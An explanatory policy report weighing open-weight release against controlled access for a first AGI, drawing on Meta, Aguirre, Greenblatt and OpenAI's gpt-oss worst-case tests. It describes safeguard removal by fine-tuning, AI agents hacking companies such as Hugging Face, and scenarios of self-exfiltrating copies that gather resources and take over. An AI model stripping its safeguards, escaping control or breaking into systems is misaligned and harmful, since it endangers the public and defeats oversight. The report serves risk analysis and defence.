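# Public release or controlled access when a developer first has AGI

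## The choice facing the first developer of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work and can act without supervision. The first developer to have one must decide who may use it. The developer could reserve the system for its own staff, open it to a few partners, sell access to the public from its own servers, or publish the model for anyone to download and run. Publishing the model spreads both its benefits and its power, and nobody can reverse it. Keeping the system closed leaves one company in control of a system that governments will want to use and rivals will want to steal or sabotage.

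The problem lasts as long as the developer's lead does. During that time, one company has a system that can do most of the work of programmers, lawyers, engineers and biologists, and nobody else has an equivalent. Nobody knows how long that would last, but one guide is the frontier lag, which is how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. If that held for AGI, withholding the system would delay public access to an equivalent by about four months, and anyone who stole it would have it about four months before the public did. The lag might well be longer for a model that outsiders aren't allowed to query, because trailing developers learn partly from the leading model's answers.

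### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ enough that the same system can qualify under one and fail under another. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, an OpenAI model long since overtaken by newer ones, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The test leaves out autonomous action, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, so a system might pass and still need a person to prompt it at each step. A contract between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft reportedly used a financial definition, requiring returns of around $100 billion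 for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

The disagreement became practical on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Neither man named a definition or a test, so AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Reliability matters just as much. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports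 that Astra can finish 12-hour tasks alone half the time, but can manage only 70-minute tasks if it must succeed four times in five. Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas as saying that it came when machines "started to have language".

Whether a system counts as AGI matters less for the question of access than two properties: the system can do expert tasks without supervision, and other actors have no substitute, meaning no other route to an equivalent capability. A system with no long-term memory would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI. But if it could break into well-defended networks unaided and nobody else had anything like it, its developer would still face the same choice between public release and controlled access.

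### Weights, training and copies

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure understates the total, since most of the computing goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released.

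Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without the data, staff or failed experiments that went into it. Control of the weights therefore matters a great deal. Secrets about method are also worth stealing, because a competitor who learns what worked can skip most of the exploration.

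Two further techniques make a finished model cheap to change or imitate. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It can add skills or remove safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities, and it requires no access to the other model's weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models on the outputs of a stronger one for about $10,000, not including the original cost of the weaker model.

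A developer can run any number of copies of the model from one file, but each copy needs chips and electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. In October 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models were equivalent to. It divided the amount of text the models process in a day by the amount a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The result was about seven million "digital workers", on the tasks that AI could then do. Epoch AI's later *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips due to ship across the industry through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on a frontier model. Even the low end would match the workforce of a large country.

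A free download does not give everyone the same power. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes available models from accessible ones, and gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which is free but so large that many people could not afford to use it. Cloud companies, large firms and governments would profit first from a published AGI because they have the computers to run it. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside frontier AI work. Everyone else might not have to wait long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 13 per year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 to run at release would cost about $77 a year later and $6 the year after.

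### From internal use to downloadable weights

The developer has a range of options that differ in how much control it keeps over the model's use, though people often describe the decision as open versus closed.

If the developer keeps the system internal, only its own staff run it. They can watch everything the model does, limit it, alter it or switch it off. The developer can also set millions of copies to work on its own research, and nobody outside can check what it has built.

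The developer can instead give access only to selected partners. They use the model through the developer's servers, usually under contract, so the developer keeps all of those powers and knows who is using the model. OpenAI began this way with Astra, giving it first to a limited set of organisations. Paying customers were to follow within days, but OpenAI reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. A developer can therefore offer one model at several levels of access at once. If a partner, such as a military, insists on running the weights on its own machines, the developer keeps only the powers that the contract gives it and the partner chooses to honour.

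Public hosted access lets anyone send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can still log and cap requests, close accounts and replace the model overnight. These controls are weaker in practice because a service that handles millions of queries a day is hard to monitor closely, especially, as Solaiman notes, in languages with few speakers online. Customers can also distil the model by training another model on its answers. Some hosts let customers fine-tune the model, and researchers have used fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, although a host that notices can end the customer's access.

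Finally, the developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. (The training data and code may stay secret, so "open source" is often the wrong name.) Groups that could never train such a system can then adapt it to a minority language or a medical speciality, keep sensitive data on their own computers, and look for flaws that the developer missed. The developer, however, gives up all control over downloaded copies. Toh and Jain note that it can no longer monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or retire the model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see who breaks it.

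*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that publication has no "undo" function. Websites that host the model file can delete it, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can post it again. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw and issues a corrected version, people exploiting the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Safety tests from before the release also lose much of their value, because they covered the developer's version and are weak evidence about the versions other people make from it.

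Under hosted access, a change on the server applies to everyone's next request, though closing an account does not retrieve attack code or training data the customer has already extracted. A developer that hosts a model this year can still publish it next year, but once it publishes, it cannot return to controlled access. Seger and colleagues expect that some models too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish as society's defences improve. Together, these points make a strong argument for delaying publication, but during the delay one company decides who gets the benefits, and people who could have used the system to defend themselves go without it.

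### Diffusion, demands for access, and attacks

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to new actors through release, leaks, theft, copying or independent development. Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately, to hospitals and criminals alike. The capabilities of closed models also spread, but more slowly, through distillation and as rivals catch up. The developer can at most control how fast a capability spreads and, for a while, who gets it first.

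A closed system also attracts demands for privileged access, meaning earlier, wider or less restricted use than others get. These demands may come from a business partner. For example, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as The Decoder described it, gave Microsoft access to any technology that OpenAI developed by 2030. Governments can press harder, and they have an obvious motive. In a survey of definitions, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early use of the term AGI to a 1997 text on international security, where it referred to machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". A state that sees AGI that way is unlikely to let a company choose its customers alone. If the company gives way, it may help concentrate power in the hands of whoever made the demand.

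Those who cannot get access to AGI by asking may try to steal the weights or the methods behind them, or to sabotage the developer. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would carry the risks of published ones, and that the thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. To keep the developer from having the system at all, a saboteur might corrupt a training run or disable a data centre. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage.

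Reducing one of these pressures tends to increase another. Suppose a company completes an AGI in March, eight months ahead of anyone else, and gives access only to its own staff because it fears that criminals would use the system to write malware. By May its government has heard of the system and wants it for intelligence work, and the company agrees. A rival state now faces an adversary with AGI and has no prospect of getting the system openly, so it has its hackers attack the company's data centres. The company could quickly remove most of the reason for theft by publishing the weights, but someone would then strip out the safeguards within days, and criminals would have the system after all. The rivalry would also continue, since the state with more chips could run more copies. If the company instead hosted the model for twenty governments, it would have fewer enemies, but it would also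 have twenty more clients whose accounts a spy could break into, and each government would press for looser restrictions than the others had.

### Evidence from nine cases

No developer has yet made this choice with a system that all sides accept as AGI, so the evidence must come from situations that partly resemble it. Nine, mostly from 2025 and 2026, are especially useful because each offers a documented decision or a worked-out argument about at least one of the three pressures. Three concern publication: Meta's promise to open-source AGI, which Anthony Aguirre argued against; OpenAI's misuse tests before it released its gpt-oss models; and Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that anyone can download. In the fourth, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and the fifth is a formal model of whom such withholding delays. Two more involve governments seeking access to Mythos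 and deciding who may use new American models. The last two are MAIM and the record of theft, copying and spying at AI companies.

These cases are imperfect stand-ins for a first AGI. In most of them, competitors were only months behind, so an actor refused by one company could go to another or wait. The holder of a first AGI would have no such competitors at the start, and both the demands and the attacks would probably be more intense than in these cases. Several cases also mainly involve one skill, breaking into computer systems, whereas AGI would cover most expert work. The formal model and MAIM are arguments about what people would do, and no one has tested either with AGI at stake. The public record is also skewed towards releases, which companies announce, and omits thefts that nobody noticed and quiet requests from intelligence agencies.

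## Meta's promise to open-source AGI and the case against it

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that the company's aim was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". VentureBeat reported that Meta would bring two of its AI research teams closer together for this purpose and would have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year. People had reason to take the promise seriously, because Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models while its main American competitors kept their best models closed.

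The word "responsibly" allowed Zuckerberg to make exceptions, as he acknowledged three months later on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would withhold a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and publishing it seemed irresponsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked which abilities would make him hesitate, Zuckerberg named none and said it would depend on which harms Meta found it could not mitigate.

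Mark Zuckerberg gave his reasons for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would stop a few companies from holding all the power, and that if everyone had good AI, large actors could use their greater computing power to check small malicious ones. He also wrote that closing the models would not keep them from China, since a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies are easy targets for spies. The second reason weakens the first. If governments and big companies can restrain criminals because they own more chips, they will also keep their advantage over ordinary citizens, so publication would leave much of the existing imbalance of power in place. And even if a skilled state would get the model anyway through spying, publication would also give it to everyone who could not have stolen it.

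Meta then became more cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it did not release the weights and offered outside developers only a private preview, which according to Fortune (2026) made the model more closed than its rivals' paid models. Safety may not have been the main reason for the change of strategy, which Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025.

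Meta reversed part of this retreat in August 2026. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to release "some open source models soon", and on October 15 the company published Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, or weights, and can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because anyone can modify an open-weight model. But Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that the company's strongest models, called Muse Wonder, are available only through its own services.

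If Meta treated AGI the same way, it would offer hosted access to it and publish a weaker model. Zuckerberg would no longer make that decision alone. Under rules he announced in the essay, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

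### Aguirre's argument against releasing AGI

In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Anthony Aguirre responds to promises like Zuckerberg's. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He argues that an AGI will spread to a great many users if its developer publishes it or fails to protect it, and that some of them will strip out its safeguards. Criminals, terrorists and rogue states will then have expertise that only advanced states have now. Finally, he expects some copies to act on their own, gather money and computers, improve themselves, and displace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. He concludes that nobody should build AGI until somebody can reliably keep it under control, so his argument doesn't support a developer that plans to build one and restrict access to it.

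Once a developer publishes the weights, they will almost certainly be copied widely. Aguirre's reasoning is weaker when he treats theft as if it would have the same result. A criminal who stole the weights might post them online, but an intelligence service would gain most by keeping them to itself. The theft would then create a second holder of AGI, not millions. Aguirre also mentions self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's computers. That would require an autonomous system, whereas people can copy the weights of any model.

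How many people could use a copied AGI depends on how much it costs to run. A single user may be able to afford it, since two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of Muse Spark Open. A group that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would still need a data centre, or the money to rent part of one.

The removal of safeguards is the best supported of Aguirre's steps. After each of Meta's Llama releases, users made "uncensored" versions. Others turned the open image generator Stable Diffusion into Unstable Diffusion, which people used to make fake sexual images of real people without their consent. When Patel objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast that anyone could reverse Meta's safety training, Zuckerberg answered "That's true" and said that people acting in bad faith would try.

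A developer can also leave dangerous material, such as virology papers, out of the training data so that an attacker has less to extract. This would work less well on AGI than on a model that mainly recalls what it has read. A human expert who missed a subject at university can learn it from the literature, and a system that matches experts could presumably do the same with papers a user gave it. This argument does not assume that AGI would act alone or improve itself, although its ability to learn would make the problem harder to fix.

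Aguirre makes a stronger claim, that release would put criminals and rogue states on an equal footing with governments. He compares release to sending America's best experts in nuclear technology, virology and computer security to share what they know with North Korea. He grants that AGI would help defenders too, but argues that the United States and its allies already have excellent experts and would gain less from more of them.

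An attacker needs more than expertise, though. Even with perfect advice, a terrorist group still has to obtain materials and equip a laboratory without anyone noticing. Zuckerberg points out in Meta's essay that defenders also own far more computers, so they can get more work out of the same model. That advantage is considerable in computer security, because a large company can set thousands of copies of a model to search its own code for flaws before an attacker finds them. Openness has already helped one defender. Business Standard reports that when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the closed ones restricted cybersecurity work.

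Biology offers less hope of this kind. More computing power may speed the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others while the disease spreads. Patel asked Zuckerberg in 2024 how open-source AI would stop someone with a bioweapon. Zuckerberg said he didn't know whether everything worked like software security, and that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had other AI to balance it. Hostile groups would therefore gain a great deal from a published AGI without becoming as powerful as states, and the danger would be greatest where extra computing does little for the defence. This could happen even if the AGI pursued no goals of its own. The cheaper it was to run, the more such groups could use it, and if it could carry out a long project without a skilled operator, people with no training could use it too.

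### Could released copies survive on their own?

The last step in Aguirre's argument depends on autonomy. He writes that a released AGI could open cryptocurrency wallets, send payments and rent servers for copies of itself without human oversight. He expects it to do so, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. He compares such copies to cane toads, zebra mussels and kudzu, species that people introduced to places where they had few natural enemies and then could not get rid of.

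A rogue copy would have to pay for its chips, and it might not earn enough from honest work to do so. If millions of people owned the same AGI, they would all be selling the same labour, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of running the model. The copy would then have little money left to expand. It would need to steal, find a human sponsor, or discover something more profitable than its competitors had.

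Stealing is a realistic option for an AI agent. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Aguirre responded to the August essay by noting that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. The incidents support his claim that AI agents can break into other people's systems even when their developers don't want them to. They also show that keeping a model closed does not prevent this, though a developer that runs a model on its own servers can at least shut it down.

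The comparison with invasive species assumes that the environment is nearly undefended. If everyone had AGI, a rogue copy would face millions of equally capable copies guarding bank accounts and servers, and it would start with fewer chips than they had. It could still take over if those copies sided with it, or if it improved itself faster than they did. Aguirre thinks both are likely, since an AGI could redesign itself and make copies that cooperate with each other. If neither happened, released copies could cause a lot of crime and be almost impossible to eradicate, but it's hard to see how they would take over.

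Aguirre also describes what other writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people hand more and more jobs and decisions to AGI because it does them better and more cheaply, until no human institution has the power to change course. This could happen just as easily with a closed AGI if the developer sold access to it. Publication would make it worse mainly because the systems could no longer be switched off at a few companies.

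### Bostrom and Alexander on openness and time

The debate is older than Meta's promise. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to share its research, and its founders argued that if many people had AI, the good systems would outnumber and restrain the bad ones. That same month, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that if researchers published every advance, the most careless developer would set the pace, because anyone could take the latest design and skip the safety work. Alexander granted that openness would be better if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since it would keep any one owner from gaining too much power.

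*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, treats the question more generally. It distinguishes between the things a developer might share, including its source code, scientific findings, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. To Bostrom, sharing safety techniques and goals looked good in both the short and the long run. Sharing code and science would probably be good at first, but it could make the race closer when advanced AI was about to arrive. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If its rivals have its code and are only a month behind, it will lose the lead by running the same tests, so it may decide to skip them.

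Alexander softened his position in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He now calls himself neutral, although he doubts that open-weight AI can last. He recalls that the early critics did not know how much computing power progress would require. They imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who had it become a leading developer. In fact, people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it without enormous numbers of chips.

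He also relies on the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones, which he estimates has been about six months for several years (Epoch AI's more recent average was four). If closed models can be made safe, their developers will encounter each dangerous ability first and have those months to warn everyone else and prepare. Alexander adds that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to make its goals reliably match human intentions, so it is wrong to picture responsible companies that have AI under control and reckless hobbyists who threaten that control.

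Alexander expects governments to react in time to misuse by criminals, because politicians rarely act on a warning but often overreact to a disaster. He thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one will be enough for governments to ban open models. He notes that the median number of deaths in the bioterrorist incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a large attack may become possible before any small one happens. But he thinks it makes no sense to wait for a warning of AI takeover, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it could win.

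Neither of Alexander's reassurances carries over well to the first AGI. He is describing open models that trail the frontier, and a developer that published its AGI as soon as it was finished would give up the lead that was supposed to provide time to prepare. If the six-month lead makes openness tolerable, that is a reason to wait at least six months before publishing. The claim that downloaders can't improve a model would also be weaker, since AGI could do the work of AI researchers, although downloaders would still be short of chips. And a government that banned open models after a first attack could stop the next release but couldn't remove copies already downloaded. Such a ban is good enough when each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, but it would fail if the model people already had could do serious damage.

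### Greenblatt's estimate of lives lost and saved

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to quantify the trade-off. He was responding to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use biological or similar weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt compares a world where models with that ability are free to download with one where only closed models have it and good safeguards stop them from helping people make or use such weapons.

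Greenblatt estimates that open models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, averaged over many possible years, in most of which nothing happens. Nearly all of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". These figures don't quite match, because an extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an extra chance of about 0.33%, or pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt says the estimate is very uncertain and depends mostly on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

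He then values each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than hosted access to the same model would. Greenblatt doubts that it would, so he thinks such releases do more harm than good on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

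The risk from later, much more powerful AI changes his verdict. He puts the chance that AI takes control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible outcomes. He thinks open models help reduce that risk because safety researchers outside the companies can examine their internal workings and retrain them however they like. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might make it harder for a group of humans to use AI in a coup. He concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths. He still declines to campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but thinks that people who worry most about AI takeover should not campaign against them either.

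The argument depends almost entirely on the size of the later risk. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths, and 100,000 deaths is one part in 16,000 of that. A year of open models would therefore save as many lives as it took if it reduced the later toll by that fraction. If it instead raised the later toll by the same fraction, for instance by helping more companies to build dangerous systems sooner, it would cause another 100,000 deaths. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models speed up general AI research and that this is probably bad. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the conclusion rests on his judgement about whether open models would raise or lower the later toll.

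Safety researchers also may not need the largest models. One reader told Greenblatt that they had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If small models are enough, developers could publish only those, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep most of the benefit for research. Greenblatt answered that people do use fairly large models and would probably move on to larger ones. He also concedes that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. A developer with AGI could give them that access without publishing the model.

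Greenblatt accepts open weights only for models well short of AGI. He thinks release would probably be bad once a model can speed up the discovery of better AI methods by a factor of perhaps 1.5, or can survive and spread by itself on computers it obtains. He is less certain about models that can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, but leans against releasing them too. An AGI that matched human experts in most fields and worked unsupervised would very probably have all three capabilities. He would also object to a release that revealed important technical advances unknown to other leading developers. He says he might change his mind about highly capable open models if the problem of controlling AI were basically solved, but even then he would worry about how many people could make extremely lethal bioweapons.

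### Openness as protection against concentrated power

Someone can accept nearly all of this and still favour publication, on the grounds that it may be worse for one company or government to have the only AGI. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI. He asked listeners to imagine going back a year or two knowing every security hole found since. They could break into almost any system, and he thought the sole owner of a very intelligent AI would be in much the same position.

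In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg extends the argument to the rest of society. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. The only business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but if every business had it, they would compete as before with better tools. He does not trust a developer to use such power kindly, because people's values conflict and a single system would have to favour some over others, however well it was trained. He writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

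Cheap accounts on a company's servers would meet part of this concern. But the company could raise the price, change the model's behaviour, or close the accounts of people it disliked, and a government could order it to. No one can take back a copy that runs on its owner's machine. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that open weights could be the difference between living as free yeomen, who own their land, and living as corporate serfs. Owning a copy matters most if someone tries to use exclusive access to AGI to seize power, because the people who would need AI to resist would be the first to lose their accounts. Publishing AGI is irreversible, but a takeover by the people who controlled it might be too.

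This is a serious argument, but Meta's own plans fall short of it. Most people would use superintelligence on Meta's servers, where a basic version would be free and anyone who wanted more computing power would bid for it at auction. In a lawsuit, the richer side could then buy more computing power for the same AI lawyer. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed. Zuckerberg also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their most advanced models, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. That may be sensible for security, but it would also give the most powerful institution in the country a head start with each new model, although Zuckerberg lists government tyranny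 among the dangers that a balance of power should prevent.

Zuckerberg plans to address the risk of biological weapons by controlling physical materials, speeding up the development of cures, and adjusting the strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. Adjusting the strategy then would come too late for any model whose weights Meta had already published.

The balance of power would be hardest to maintain if AI learned to improve itself, as Zuckerberg recognises. He suggests that a self-improving system might get a hundred times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same amount of electricity. At that rate, a project with just over 1% of the world's computing power could produce more intelligence than everyone else combined. Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals.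 But even a majority of the world's chips would not protect them against a rival with a hundredfold lead in efficiency. The others could restore the balance only if they made the same discoveries at about the same time or the leader shared its discoveries as it made them. Bostrom feared that such openness about technical advances would tighten the race, and Greenblatt would keep those advances out of a public release.

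## OpenAI's misuse tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it needs to know what a capable adversary could do with them. Testing the model as released isn't enough, because an attacker might train it to stop refusing harmful requests, teach it more about a dangerous subject or give it better tools.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI looked for the answer by attacking its own model. It was about to publish gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they made the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind ChatGPT.)

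### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers imagined an adversary who had skilled engineers, specialised training data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous given that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which would cost about $8 million at $4 an hour.

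OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. It removed the safeguards by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of these requests and kept its general abilities.

OpenAI's researchers also tried to add dangerous skills to the model. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist practice material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which a player must break into a program or system and retrieve hidden text. They did not try to make the model better at AI research, because its ability was far from a worrying level and they doubted that more training would change that.

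OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's capability as "High" if the model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. They also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

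### The scores and the decision to release

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three tests. In two of those, models had to correct faulty laboratory procedures, and no model reached OpenAI's human expert baselines, which were 54% for published procedures and 36.4% for unpublished ones.

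The altered model was generally the best open-weight model at biology, though often by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on published procedures, but clearly ahead of all three Chinese models on unpublished procedures. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

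The cybersecurity training achieved almost nothing. On professional-level challenges the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network break-ins unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

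Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. A developer that improves a model's general ability to finish long tasks may therefore make it better at hacking without meaning to. The low scores from 2025 are no reason to feel reassured about later systems, one of which carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

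OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after malicious fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it published the weights on August 5. Before the release, it had asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

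The conclusion about biology depended heavily on timing. SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek's model, the strongest open-weight model available at the time, and found gpt-oss about three to five points ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI then cited them as evidence that gpt-oss added little. The comparison had changed because other companies had released more capable models that anyone could download, not because gpt-oss had become safer.

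### Marginal risk

OpenAI was using an idea from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the extra harm people could do with them compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. By this standard, a model that repeats dangerous-sounding facts from Wikipedia adds little risk.

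Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An assessor identifies the threat and who would carry it out, estimates how much of that harm already happens, and examines how society defends against it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for that. The models added a great deal to the problem of fake sexual images of real people, because people without technical skill could use the models to make such images.

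OpenAI's study concentrates on the fourth step. It compares test scores but does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how often existing defences would stop them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

The method has a further problem when many developers use it one after another. Suppose today's open models create a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and every developer promises never to raise the existing risk by more than a tenth. The first release raises the chance to 1.1%, a change too small for anyone to measure. The next developer starts from 1.1% and may raise it to 1.21%. With six such releases a year, the chance is about 1.8% after one year, 3.1% after two and 9.8% after four. The risk is then nearly ten times what it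 was, even though all 24 releases stayed within the limit.

Better defences could lower the risk again, but nobody can withdraw the earlier models. Wallace and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual increase and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. One way is to set a fixed limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. Another is to compare a world with open models of a given ability to a world without them, as Greenblatt did in his estimate of lives lost. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the AI developer Z.AI recommend a wider safety margin for open weights in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), because a developer can do so little after release.

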